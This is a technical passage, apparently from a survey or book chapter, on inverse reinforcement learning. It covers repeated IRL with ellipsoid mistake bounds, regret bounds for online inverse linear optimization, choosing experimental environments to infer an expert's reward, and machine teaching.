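In a binary search, one wrong choice permanently rules out the true reward. Suppose the true reward is 0.3 and the expert in state A mistakenly leaves in the first task. The range becomes −1 to 0, and even if the expert makes no more mistakes, the estimate after seven tasks is −0.008. The six consecutive decisions to stay would be a warning sign, and the observer could check for a mistake by repeating the first task.

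Mistakes between nearly equal options cause much smaller errors. In the seventh task, the sum of the two rewards in state A is only 0.003. At a temperature of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a soft-optimal expert would stay just 51 percent of the time. The wrong choice there still gives an estimate of 0.289, within about 0.01 of the truth. In general, if the expert makes a single mistake, the final error is the size of the sum it misjudged plus at most $2^{-n}$. The search therefore tolerates an expert who sometimes confuses options of similar value, but not one who misunderstands the environment.

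Rewards that depend on the action also cause errors in the search. Suppose the expert loses 0.2 each time it moves to the reference state. It then stays in state A as long as the sum of rewards there, divided by $1-\gamma$, is above −0.2. The search converges to 0.40 instead of 0.3 at a discount factor of 0.5, and to 0.32 at a discount factor of 0.9. A second expert with a different discount factor would reveal this error, but neither algorithm requires one.

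A state must also mean the same thing to the expert in every environment. A driver may mind boxing in a car mainly because its owner will come back and be angry. If the artificial environment has no owner, the driver may be content to stay parked there, and the observer will conclude that the driver doesn't mind blocking other people's cars. Similarly, if a mouse can stay on a food square forever, it will stop valuing the food once it is full. The experimenter could include hunger in the state, but would then need to control how hungry the mouse is.

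The searches can't detect any of these failures, because every possible sequence of stay and leave decisions fits some reward. In the tournaments, for example, the expert never compares the same two states twice, and never has to choose between A and C after choosing A over B and B over C. To check for these failures, the observer would have to set extra tasks. The most useful would be ordinary ones, such as parking on a real street, where the observer uses the estimated reward to predict what the driver will do and then watches.

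## Repeated inverse reinforcement learning when the tasks are given

An observer usually cannot choose the expert's tasks. For this case, Amin and colleagues propose a second protocol, in which the observer, now better called a learner, also acts on the expert's behalf, as a self-driving car would. The expert still maximizes the sum of its lasting reward $\theta$ and a known task reward $R$.

In each round, a task arrives and the learner proposes a policy. The learner's loss is how much less reward per step this policy earns than the best policy for the task. If the loss is at most a tolerance $\epsilon$, the expert accepts the proposal and demonstrates nothing. Otherwise, the round counts as a mistake and the expert demonstrates the best policy. The aim is to make few mistakes, however many tasks arrive.

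The expert has to judge every proposal, but only with a yes or no. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable and argue that a loss the expert fails to notice shouldn't count as a mistake.

The tasks may come in any order, even the worst one for the learner, so no algorithm can guarantee finding $\theta$. Suppose the same task comes back every day with a task reward of zero. One policy in one environment doesn't determine the reward, but the learner can copy the first demonstration forever without knowing the reward. If the learner errs on an unfamiliar task, however, it learns something new about $\theta$ from the demonstration it gets.

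### From policies to vectors

Let $x$ be the list of the discounted shares of time that a policy spends in each state. The policy's reward per step is the sum, over all states, of the share of time multiplied by the reward there. The shares add up to one, and the reward in the reference state is zero by convention, so we can drop that state from the list and keep the other $d$. (If the task reward isn't zero in the reference state, we first subtract its value there from every state's task reward.) With $x^*$ for the expert's list and $x$ for the learner's, the loss is

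$$\ell = (\theta + R)\cdot(x^* - x).$$

The environment now matters only because it determines which lists are available, and proposing a policy means picking a vector from a known set. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are $4^{100}$ policies that always take the same action in a given state, but the bound below doesn't depend on the size of the set. The same reduction works if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The list then contains the discounted average of each feature, and $d$ is the number of features, however many states there are.

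### Cutting through the center

The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a ball stretched along some directions, that always contains $\theta$. At the start it is the smallest ball around all reward vectors with entries between −1 and 1, which has radius $\sqrt{d}$. In each task, the learner acts as if the center $c$ of the ellipsoid were the true reward and proposes the policy with the highest $(c+R)\cdot x$. It updates the ellipsoid only after a mistake, by cutting it in half with a plane through the center, keeping the half that agrees with the demonstration, and drawing the smallest ellipsoid around that half.

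As an example, let states A and B from the binary search have true lasting rewards of 0.3 and −0.6, with a tolerance of 0.1. The first ellipsoid is a disc of radius 1.41 around (0, 0). The first task offers a choice between staying in the reference state and moving to B for good, with a task reward of 0.2 in B. The learner estimates a total of 0.2 for B and proposes to move. The true total is −0.4, so this is a mistake, and the expert demonstrates staying. The learner then discards the half of the disc where B's reward is positive. The smallest ellipse around the other half has its center at (0, −0.47), so the learner will stay if it gets the same task again.

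To see why mistakes must run out, write $\delta = x^* - x$. A mistake means that $(\theta+R)\cdot\delta > \epsilon$. The learner chose the best list under its own estimate, so $(c+R)\cdot\delta \leq 0$. Subtracting the two removes the task reward:

$$(\theta - c)\cdot\delta > \epsilon.$$

The learner can therefore discard every candidate $\theta'$ with $(\theta'-c)\cdot\delta < 0$ without discarding the true $\theta$. Any discarded candidate satisfies $(\theta-\theta')\cdot\delta > \epsilon$. The absolute values of the entries of $\delta$ sum to at most 2, so $\theta'$ differs from $\theta$ by more than $\epsilon/2$ in at least one state.

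Hence no cut removes a candidate within $\epsilon/2$ of $\theta$ in every state. Even if $\theta$ lies in a corner of the allowed range, these candidates fill a box with sides $\epsilon/2$, which contains a ball of radius $\epsilon/4$. The ellipsoid can never become smaller than that ball.

But every mistake shrinks it. A standard result from linear programming states that the smallest ellipsoid around half of an ellipsoid has at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$ times the original volume. Volume grows as the $d$-th power of the radius, so after $M$ mistakes

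$$(\sqrt{d})^d\, e^{-M/(2(d+1))} \geq (\epsilon/4)^d, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad M \leq 2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}.$$

(The printed version has two slips. The pseudocode leaves the task reward out of the learner's choice, and one inequality in the proof has $\theta + c$ where it needs $\theta - c$.)

For $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 1,065 mistakes. A learner who could choose the tasks would need only four to find every reward to within 0.1, and five to guarantee a loss below 0.1 in every later task.

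### How much of this is unavoidable

Some of the difference comes from the protocol. Amin and colleagues prove that, for any learner, some sequence of tasks causes on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ mistakes on average, even if the learner randomizes.

Each task in their construction offers the choice from the example above, between the reference state and one other state. The learner must judge whether the lasting reward and the task reward in that other state have a positive sum. The tasks first go through the $d$ states one at a time with a task reward of zero. If the lasting rewards are random numbers between −1 and 1, the learner is wrong about half the time, whatever it does. On each later pass, the task reward in each state shifts the remaining range for the sum so that it is again centered on zero, and the learner can again only guess. Each pass roughly halves the ranges, until the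 sums are too small for a wrong guess to count as a mistake.

This is the same binary search as in the previous section, except that someone else chooses the tasks. Each task now gives information about one state instead of all of them at once, and the learner must commit to an answer before it sees the correct one. For $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the proof guarantees that the learner makes at least five mistakes on average.

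That leaves a gap between $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ and $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$, a factor of slightly more than $d$. Most of this gap comes from using an ellipsoid. Each cut removes half the volume, but the new ellipsoid covers so much of the discarded half that, in ten dimensions, the lemma guarantees a reduction of only 4.4 percent.

The learner could keep the exact set of remaining candidates instead and act on its center of gravity. By a theorem of Grünbaum, any plane through the center of gravity of a convex set leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume, or 37 percent, on each side. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, use this theorem for a related problem, and it also applies here. The candidates start as a box with sides of length 2, and the box with sides $\epsilon/2$ still survives every cut, so $(1-1/e)^M \geq (\epsilon/4)^d$.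 This gives

$$M \leq 2.2\, d \log\frac{4}{\epsilon},$$

or about 80 mistakes in the example, and matches the order of the lower bound. The drawback is computational. The exact set gains at least one new face with each cut, and its center of gravity is hard to compute in many dimensions, whereas an ellipsoid is always just a matrix and a center.

### Few mistakes without the reward

The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them. A learner that has made no mistakes in its last million tasks may have found the reward, or it may not yet have been given a task that would expose its error.

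Amin and colleagues show that if no possible task could lead to another mistake, however the learner breaks ties, then the center $c$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward $\theta$ in every state. To prove this, suppose $c$ is off by more than $\epsilon$ in state $j$, and consider a task with $R = -c$ that offers a choice between the reference state and state $j$. The learner's estimate of the total reward is zero for both, so it might pick either. The true difference between them is $\theta(j) - c(j)$, which is larger than $\epsilon$ in absolute value, so one of the two picks is a mistake.

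The condition covers every task that could arise, including those that never do, so the learner can't check it from its record. The learner also can't make the condition hold, because it doesn't set the tasks. If someone did set tasks with $R = -c$, they would test the learner's estimate directly, one state at a time.

### When the expert shows single runs

So far the expert has judged whole policies and demonstrated whole lists of time shares, but a real driver sees the car make one trip and can show one trip in return. Amin and colleagues change the protocol in three ways so that the expert can work with single trips.

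The first change is how the expert spots mistakes. The total reward of one run depends on luck, so a good policy can produce a bad run. The expert therefore judges each action separately, and objects if the best plan starting with that action is worse than the best plan overall by more than $\epsilon$ per step. This requires the expert to know the value of plans that were not followed, which the first protocol does not require.

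The second change is to start the expert's demonstration in the state where the learner erred. A fresh run from the beginning of the task might never reach that state, and it might earn less on average than the learner's run did. For example, suppose the learner errs only in a very rewarding state that it reaches by luck. Every run in which it errs then includes that state, but a fresh run by the expert usually won't.

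Finally, the learner collects a batch of mistakes before each cut to the ellipsoid. One run gives only a noisy estimate of how the expert divides its time, and a cut based on it might remove the true reward. The learner adds up the differences between the expert's runs and its own expected behavior over the batch, and makes one cut from the sum. Each run has to be long enough that the discounted remainder doesn't matter, which takes 48 steps at a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1.

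With high probability, the number of mistakes is then at most of order $d^2/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The new factor of $1/\epsilon^2$ is the size of a batch, because the noise in an average of $n$ runs shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the learner has to detect a difference of about $\epsilon$. At a tolerance of 0.1, this factor multiplies the bound by 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner keeps acting on the same center while it collects a batch, so if the same task keeps coming back, the learner can repeat the same mistake until the batch is full.

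### Counting total loss

With a tolerance of 0.1, a learner that loses 0.09 in every task never makes a mistake, but its total loss grows forever. Later research mostly bounds the total loss, called regret, in a simpler setting. In each round the learner sees a set of actions, each described by $d$ numbers, and recommends one. It then sees which action the expert would have chosen. The expert maximizes a weighted sum of the $d$ numbers, with fixed weights that the learner doesn't know. For example, a navigation service suggests a route and then sees which one the user takes. Researchers call this problem contextual inverse optimization, contextual recommendation or online inverse linear optimization.

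The learner sees the expert's choice after every round, not only after large losses as in the mistake protocol. But it doesn't receive the mistake protocol's binary signal about how suboptimal it was, a difference that Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) point out in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*. Without that signal, a learner whose recommendation differs from the expert's choice can't tell whether its recommendation was equally good or much worse.

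Besbes and colleagues also show that a learner who acts on the center of the set of remaining candidates can suffer a total loss that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The natural center is the weight vector whose largest angle to any remaining candidate is smallest, which is the best choice if only one round remains. But this center can lie on the edge of the set. An adversary can then offer two actions that look almost equally good from the center, such that the learner picks the worse one. The demonstration rules out only a small part of the set, the center barely moves, and the adversary can do the same again. Besbes and colleagues avoid this by enclosing the candidates in a cone with an elliptical cross-section, whose center is always well inside, and by leaving the cone unchanged when the recommendation was nearly optimal.

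Gollapudi and colleagues reduce the problem to a geometric game. In each round, the learner names a point $p$ as its estimate of the true weights $\theta$, and an adversary answers with a unit vector $v$ such that $\theta$ lies at least as far along $v$ as $p$ does. The learner's loss in the game is the distance $r = (\theta - p)\cdot v$. For recommendations, the learner recommends the action that is best under $p$ and takes $v$ to be the direction from that action to the expert's choice. The inequality from the ellipsoid proof shows that this $v$ meets the condition on the adversary's answer. If all actions lie within distance 1 of the origin, two actions are at most 2 apart, so the loss from the recommendation is at most $2r$.

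Ellipsoid methods guarantee that some cut will soon pass close to the hidden point. As Gollapudi and colleagues note, these methods don't guarantee that later cuts will also be close, so the bounds on mistakes don't carry over to total loss.

### Bounds that don't grow with time

No learner can guarantee a total loss below order $\sqrt{d}$. Suppose each of the expert's weights is independently $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ with equal probability, and round $i$ offers a choice between gaining and losing one unit of the $i$-th quantity. Earlier rounds give no information about the $i$-th weight, so the learner chooses wrongly half the time and loses $2/\sqrt{d}$ when it does. Its average total loss after $d$ rounds is therefore $\sqrt{d}$.

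For years the upper bounds either grew with the number of rounds $T$ or grew exponentially with $d$. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) kept the logarithmic growth in $T$ but made the computation per round independent of $T$. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) removed the growth in $T$ for action sets with a special combinatorial structure called M-convexity, and described finding a finite bound polynomial in $d$ as an important open problem. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (August 2026) solved that problem for arbitrary action sets. Its learner takes a weighted vote among many approximate candidates at several levels of precision, which requires an impractical amount of computation when $d$ is large.

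In September, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced the vote with a short update rule that never rules out any candidate, in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*. The learner keeps an estimate $p$, which starts at zero, and a matrix $H$, which records how much it has learned in each direction. After each answer $v$, it increases $H$ along $v$ and moves $p$ by a fixed multiple of $H^{-1}v$, so its steps are shorter in directions it has already learned more about.

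The proof follows the squared distance from $p$ to $\theta$ in the norm defined by $H$. Each round lowers it by at least $\alpha r - \alpha^2 s^2$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $s^2 = v\cdot H^{-1}v$ is large only for unfamiliar directions. The squared distance can't fall below zero, so the total of the $r$'s is finite if the total of the $s^2$'s is. To bound the total of the $s^2$'s, Cai and colleagues use the trace of $H^{-1/2}$, which starts at $d$, falls by at least a fixed multiple of $s^2$ each round, and can't become negative.

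Increasing $H$ also lengthens the measured distance to $\theta$, so Cai and colleagues have to keep the increases small, which costs them a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, remove this factor. They undo each increase once $p$ has moved far enough, along the direction of the increase, from where it was when they made it. An increase that they undo pays for itself, and the $s^2$'s of those that remain add up to at most $9d$. If $B$ is the largest possible length of the vector of weights, and the step size is $\alpha = B/(3\sqrt{d})$, then

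$$\alpha \sum_t r_t \;\leq\; B^2 + \tfrac{9}{8}\,\alpha^2 \cdot 9d \;=\; \tfrac{17}{8}\,B^2.$$

Dividing by $\alpha$ shows that the $r$'s add up to at most $6.375\,B\sqrt{d}$. With $B = 1$ and the factor of 2 from the reduction, the total loss is at most $12.75\sqrt{d}$, however long the learner runs.

| Source | Order of the bound on total loss | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Besbes and colleagues | $d^4\log T$ | Polynomial in $d$ and $T$ |
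| Gollapudi and colleagues | $d\log T$, or exponential in $d\log d$ | Polynomial in $d$ and $T$ |
| *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* | $d\log T$ | Polynomial in $d$, the same in every round |
| *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* | $d\log d$, for M-convex sets only | |
| *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* | $d$ | Exponential in $d$ |
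| Cai and colleagues | $d$ | Polynomial in $d$, the same in every round |
| Gupta and colleagues | $\sqrt{d}$ | Polynomial in $d$ and $T$ |

Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, had reached regret of order $\sqrt{d}$ shortly before, but with a randomized method, a constant of about two million and no polynomial bound on the running time. The best lower bound is now $\sqrt{d}$ and the best upper bound is $12.75\sqrt{d}$. It is still unknown whether a learner can achieve order $\sqrt{d}$ with work per round that doesn't depend on $T$.

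These results are only weeks old. An AI system built on Google's Gemini 4 model produced the first complete proof of the $12.75\sqrt{d}$ bound. Gupta and colleagues checked the proof themselves and also report a verification in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

The new algorithm also works for the tasks of Amin and colleagues, because the known task reward cancels just as it did in the ellipsoid proof. A lasting reward with $d$ entries between −1 and 1 can have length $\sqrt{d}$, so the bound becomes $12.75\,d$ in their units. If the expert demonstrates after every task, a learner with $d = 10$ loses at most 127.5 in total over all tasks, so it can lose more than 0.1 at most 1,275 times. This guarantee is slightly weaker than the ellipsoid's limit of 1,065 times. At a tolerance of 0.01, the limits are 12,750 for the new algorithm and 1,571 for the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid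 gives the better guarantee against losses above the tolerance, but it doesn't limit the number of smaller losses.

A finite total loss doesn't mean finitely many errors, since the errors can keep getting smaller. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) limits the number of errors, whatever their size, but assumes a uniform margin between the best action and the others. Cai and colleagues point out that a learner with a small total loss recommends about as well as the expert without ever identifying the weights.

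### Experts who fall short

Few experts always choose the best action, but Cai and colleagues' proof requires only that the expert's choice in each round be at least as good, by the expert's own standard, as the learner's recommendation. Under this assumption, the bound limits the learner's loss relative to the expert's choices rather than the best available actions.

Keeping loss low relative to the best action is much harder with such an expert. Gollapudi and colleagues study a user who picks something at least as good as the best item on a short list of recommendations. If the user simply accepts a suggestion, the learner gets no hint that a better option exists elsewhere. Gollapudi and colleagues construct a case with lists of two and a number of actions exponential in $d$, where any learner's total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds until it is exponential in $d$.

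An expert may also do worse than the learner. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) bounds the learner's loss relative to the expert's choices by order $\sqrt{d} + d^{1/4}\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the total amount by which the expert's choices fall short of the best ones. The learner doesn't need to know $D$. If the expert is always optimal, $D$ is zero and the bound is again of order $\sqrt{d}$.

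A soft-optimal expert keeps taking suboptimal actions, so in tasks where its choices matter, $D$ grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the bound on the learner's total loss grows with the square root of that number. The average loss per round still goes to zero, but the total is no longer guaranteed to stay finite.

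## Choosing from a limited set of environments

Most observers have some control over the environment, but can't build any environment they like. For example, an experimenter may only be able to add walls to a mouse's maze. Amin and Singh model this by letting the learner choose from a fixed collection of environments. Trying all of them would give the learner all the information it can get, but if each experiment is expensive, the learner has to decide which few to run.

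Amin and Singh measure progress by the volume of the feasible set. A reward with one number per state is a point in a box, and each observed policy rules out the rewards in the box that are inconsistent with it. The learner tries to remove as much volume as possible with a given number of experiments. If the learner considers some rewards more likely than others, it can use probability instead of volume.

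### Why later experiments rule out less

Suppose that states A, B and C have unknown rewards between 0 and 1, so that the possible rewards form a cube, and that an experiment can show which of two states the expert prefers. If the first experiment shows that the expert prefers A to C, it rules out half the cube. If the learner already knew that A has a higher reward than B, the same result would rule out only a sixth of the cube, leaving the third where A has the highest reward. If the learner also knew that B has a higher reward than C, the result would rule out nothing.

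In general, a result removes from the feasible set the rewards that contradict it. The feasible set shrinks as the learner gets more results, so a new result can't remove more rewards than it would have removed earlier. A function with diminishing returns like this is called submodular.

The learner has to choose an environment before it knows how the expert will act there. Under Amin and Singh's greedy rule, it therefore judges each environment by the least volume that the expert's behavior could remove from the set of remaining rewards. This is the minimum over all policies that the expert might follow under those rewards. The learner then picks the environment where this minimum is largest.

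Let $\mathrm{OPT}_n$ be the largest volume that a plan of $n$ experiments is guaranteed to remove, where each experiment may depend on earlier results. Amin and Singh prove that the greedy rule removes at least $\mathrm{OPT}_n - \epsilon$ after $n\ln(\mathrm{OPT}_n/\epsilon)$ experiments.

The proof imagines that every environment gives its least helpful result, and that a helper knows all these results in advance. The helper could remove a volume of $\mathrm{OPT}_n$ with at most $n$ environments. Adding the helper's experiments to those the learner has already run would therefore close the remaining gap to $\mathrm{OPT}_n$. Because returns diminish, at least one of these experiments would close $1/n$ of the gap on its own. The greedy rule picks an environment at least as good as that one, so if $f_B$ is the volume removed after $B$ experiments,

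$$\mathrm{OPT}_n - f_B \;\leq\; \mathrm{OPT}_n\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^B \;\leq\; \mathrm{OPT}_n\, e^{-B/n}.$$

For example, if the best plan of 10 experiments is guaranteed to remove some share of the box, about 46 greedily chosen experiments remove at least that share minus 1 percentage point.

However, volume is a poor guide to accuracy when there are many states. With 100 states, shortening every side of the box by only 4.5 percent leaves 1 percent of its volume, so a learner could rule out 99 percent of the box and still know very little about any single reward. For the greedy rule to match a plan that narrows every reward to a hundredth of its range, $\epsilon$ would have to be about $10^{-200}$ of the box, and under the theorem the rule could then need up to 460 times as many experiments as the plan.

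### Mazes chosen by volume

In 2016, Amin and Singh tested the rule on a simulated agent in a 10-by-10 grid where the learner chooses the walls. In each of 20 simulations, one random square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. The agent's discount factor is 0.8. The learner sees the agent's full policy in each maze. The error is the largest difference between the true and the estimated reward in any square.

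The greedy rule only chooses the mazes, so the learner still has to pick one reward from the feasible set. Amin and Singh extend Ng and Russell's linear program to several environments. For each state, the extended program finds the smallest gap in value between the agent's action and any alternative across all the mazes. It maximizes the sum of these gaps minus a penalty on the size of the rewards.

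Doubling a reward doubles both the margins and the penalty. The program therefore either scales the reward up until some square reaches 10, the limit known to the learner, or returns zero everywhere. It returns zero once the penalty weight reaches about 1, and Amin and Singh used 0.5. The penalty also favors rewards that are zero in most squares. The program therefore chooses a scale and shift, which can't be determined from the agent's behavior. The true reward in these simulations happens to fit both choices.

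Amin and Singh tested learning from a single maze, using 100 random mazes with ten penalty weights each. Even the best combination of maze and weight had an average error above 5, more than half the largest reward.

The learner then saw a new maze in each round, chosen by either the greedy rule or one of two random rules. One random rule places each wall with probability 0.5. The other draws a separate density for each row and column of walls, which gives more varied mazes. After 25 rounds, the average error was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better random rule. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 rounds.

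A learner that found the best square and assigned zero to all the others would have an error of exactly 1. On average, a learner given 25 random mazes did little better than that, while the greedily chosen mazes also revealed the squares worth 1. The error under the random rules seemed to level off, and Amin and Singh suggest that typical random mazes provided no further information.

The simulations only approximate the greedy rule. In each round, the learner compares only 10 candidate mazes and estimates volumes from 1,000 rewards sampled from the feasible set, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. When the learner sees only recorded paths, Amin and Singh also fill in the agent's choices in unvisited squares arbitrarily. This can eliminate the true reward if the agent would have chosen differently there.

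### When only the task reward can change

Some observers can't change the environment but can offer different task rewards in it. What they can learn depends on how much the policies' lists of discounted time shares differ. Amin and colleagues measure this with a score they call the spread, which is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the lists with the average list subtracted from each. It shows how much the lists vary in the direction where they vary least.

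Their Theorem 4 says that if the spread is positive, some sequence of task rewards brings the learner's estimate of the lasting reward to within

$$\epsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{(K-1)/2}}{\text{spread}}$$

of the truth in every state. Here $K$ is the number of lists and $\epsilon$ is the loss that the expert tolerates.

For example, suppose the expert can spend all its time in a reference state, in state A or in state B. Leaving out the reference state, the three lists are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The spread is 0.58, so the error is at most $1.7\epsilon$. If the expert could spend at most a tenth of its time in B, the third list would be (0, 0.1). The spread would fall to 0.07 and the bound would rise to $14\epsilon$, because even a large error in B's reward would lower the learner's return only slightly in any task.

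The spread can also be zero when the expert has real choices. Suppose the expert can reach B only from A, and every visit to A leads to exactly one step in B. With a discount factor of 0.9, the share of time in B is then always 0.9 times the share in A. Task rewards can identify the lasting reward in A plus 0.9 times the one in B, but not each reward separately.

The proof uses the ellipsoid algorithm and, as before, a task reward of $-c$, which makes all policies look equally good to a learner whose estimate is $c$. If $c$ is wrong by more than the bound, two policies differ in true value by more than $\epsilon$, and choosing the worse one counts as a mistake. The algorithm can make only a limited number of mistakes, so the error must eventually fall below the bound. The theorem needs its assumption about ties because the learner doesn't know which policy is worse.

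The bound also grows with $K$, and an environment can have exponentially many policies. Amin and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any selection of the lists, so we can apply it to a few lists that differ widely.

### Choosing by the cost of being wrong

A learner that wants to act well in new environments doesn't need to rule out every wrong reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore choose environments by how much the learner's uncertainty could cost it. The learner keeps a probability for each candidate reward $R$. In an environment with transitions $T$, let $V^*_{R,T}$ be the highest total reward possible under $R$, and let $V^\pi_{R,T}$ be the total for policy $\pi$. The learner picks the environment that solves

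$$\max_T\,\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_{R,T}-V^\pi_{R,T}\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the loss from following $\pi$ when the true reward is $R$. Its average over the candidate rewards is the Bayesian regret. The learner finds the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret in each environment, then selects the environment where this minimum is highest. Because totals are linear in the reward, the policy with the lowest regret is the best one for the average of the candidate rewards.

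The regret rule and the volume rule can choose different environments. Suppose that in one environment the candidates split evenly between two options, but taking the wrong one loses only 0.01. In another, nine candidates in ten prefer the first option and would lose 1 by taking the second, while the tenth would lose 5 by taking the first. The volume rule selects the first environment, because either result removes half the candidates. The regret rule selects the second, because the best policy there has an average regret of 0.5, compared with 0.005 in the first.

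Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the regret is zero in every environment in the collection, the average reward leads to an optimal policy in all of them. Losses can't be negative, so their average is zero only if every candidate reward, including the true one, has zero loss. The learner may still be uncertain about the reward, as with the commuter's taste for sunny weather, but the uncertainty doesn't affect its decisions in any of these environments. The rule also avoids useless environments, such as a maze where walls trap the expert far from anything of value. All policies are equally good there, so the regret is zero.

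Kleine Buening and colleagues developed two algorithms. ED-BIRL, for small problems, samples candidate rewards according to how well they explain all the runs so far, assuming that the expert is Boltzmann-rational. ED-AIRL, for larger problems, builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It learns one reward shared by all the observed environments, with a separate shaping function for each, and also learns a candidate reward from each environment alone. It then picks the environment where acting on the shared reward would lose the most, averaged over the candidates. The number of policies it must train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

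Experiments published in 2024 tested ED-BIRL in a maze with three goal squares worth 1 and lava squares worth −1. The learner could add obstacles and saw two expert runs in each of three mazes. ED-BIRL located all three goals and nearly all of the lava. With a fixed maze, the learner found only the nearest goal, because the expert never went to the others. Random obstacles didn't reveal all the goals either, and sometimes made the maze unsolvable. In a second layout, random mazes revealed only one goal, and even eight of them didn't reveal all three.

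Their larger experiments used a maze with continuous movement and four simulated robots, called Hopper, HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Ant. For each task, the learner could choose from 20 variants with different walls, body shapes or gravity. It saw 50 expert runs in total, spread over 10 variants of the maze or 5 of each robot. Kleine Buening and colleagues then trained new policies on the learned rewards in 10 other variants. In this table of average scores and their standard errors, 0 is the score of random actions and 100 is that of the expert:

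| Task | ED-AIRL | Random choice of environments | One environment | Copying the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 | 22 ± 0 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | 27 ± 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 | −14 ± 1 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 | 130 ± 1 |
| Ant | −86 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 | −97 ± 5 | 69 ± 1 |

(The copying score for Hopper comes from the paper's appendix. The main text gives −6, which appears to be a slip.)

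Observing several environments clearly helped in Hopper, and average scores were also higher with several environments in the other tasks. There is weaker evidence that choosing the environments carefully is better than choosing them at random. ED-AIRL scored higher than random choice in the maze and Swimmer, but the standard errors are large, and random choice scored slightly higher in Hopper and HalfCheetah. In Ant, all three reward-learning methods did worse than random actions. Copying worked best in Swimmer and Ant, where the expert's behavior carried over well to the new variants.

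The maze also shows why more runs in one environment don't help. The agent could collect three targets in any order, but the expert always collected them from right to left. The single-environment method learned a reward for that order. If a wall blocked the right-hand target, this reward would penalize the agent for collecting the others. Extra runs in the same maze did not significantly improve the method's score, while ED-AIRL improved up to about 25 runs. ED-AIRL also consistently avoided mazes that resembled the original and a maze in which the agent couldn't move.

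### A teacher who already knows the reward

A teacher who knows the reward can choose environments by predicting what the expert will do in them, which a learner can't do. In the earlier binary search, the learner needed seven tasks to find a lasting reward of 0.3 to within 0.01, but a teacher would need only two. The expert stays with a task reward of −0.295 and leaves with −0.305, so the lasting reward must be between 0.295 and 0.305. Two tasks would be enough for any other precision too, and the same two could cover every state at once.

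Teaching is useful when a person knows what they want and needs to convey it to a machine, but it doesn't help a scientist find out what a mouse values. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher who chooses from a collection of environments and can demonstrate the task, say which of two runs is better, correct a run, or stop one early. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the teacher makes no errors, so each piece of feedback gives one or more linear inequalities on the weights.

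Their method, HSCOT, first lists every distinct inequality that some feedback in some training environment could produce. It then selects environments greedily, each time adding the one that covers the most remaining inequalities, until none remain. Finally, it selects individual pieces of feedback from those environments in the same way.

This is greedy set cover, a standard method for covering a list with few sets, but Larian and colleagues don't prove how close the two steps together come to the smallest possible amount of teaching. The method may also use more feedback than the learner needs, because the list leaves out duplicates but not inequalities that follow from others. For example, "A beats C" counts separately even if the list already includes "A beats B" and "B beats C".

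Larian and colleagues prove that one environment may not be enough, however much feedback the teacher gives. If runs in a second environment differ along some direction in feature space in which all runs in the first are alike, then some wrong weights fit all possible feedback from the first environment but contradict feedback from the second. Adding a large enough multiple of a vector in that direction to the true weights gives such wrong weights, because it changes no comparison between runs in the first environment but reverses at least one in the second. This is the same obstacle as a spread of zero, and here adding an environment removes it.

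The best kind of feedback depends on how much the teacher can give. In a small example with two features, demonstrations narrowed down the reward weights the most at every budget from 1 to 20 pieces of feedback, because each demonstration compares the chosen action with all its alternatives. Comparisons between runs did almost as well at 15 to 20. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the weights more than any other kind, since the teacher can rank any two runs, including those that start in different states or are both suboptimal.

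Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on two sets of 50 grids, one of them with lava, and held out 10 grids in each set to test the learned rewards. They compared it with a teacher that picks the same amount of feedback at random. In the ordinary grids, rewards taught by HSCOT with any kind of feedback led to optimal behavior in the held-out grids, while random teaching left substantial losses. HSCOT also covered the whole list of inequalities, while random teaching covered only a small fraction.

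HSCOT needed an average of 4.3 of the ordinary grids for demonstrations and up to 12 of the lava grids for early stops. The random teacher used 5.2 and 15, so most of HSCOT's advantage came from better choices rather than from using more environments. Across all 50 lava grids, Larian and colleagues found that rewards taught with early stops left an average loss of 0.188, while those taught with the other three kinds of feedback caused no loss on average. An early stop compares a run only with a version of itself that halts partway, so it gives no information about features that the run never encounters.

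## Experts of unequal skill or unknown ways of choosing

The results so far assume that the observer knows the rule that turns a reward into behavior, with the expert either optimal or soft-optimal at a known temperature. But people who want the same thing can differ in how reliably they pursue it, and an observer who pools their behavior may infer a reward that none of them has.

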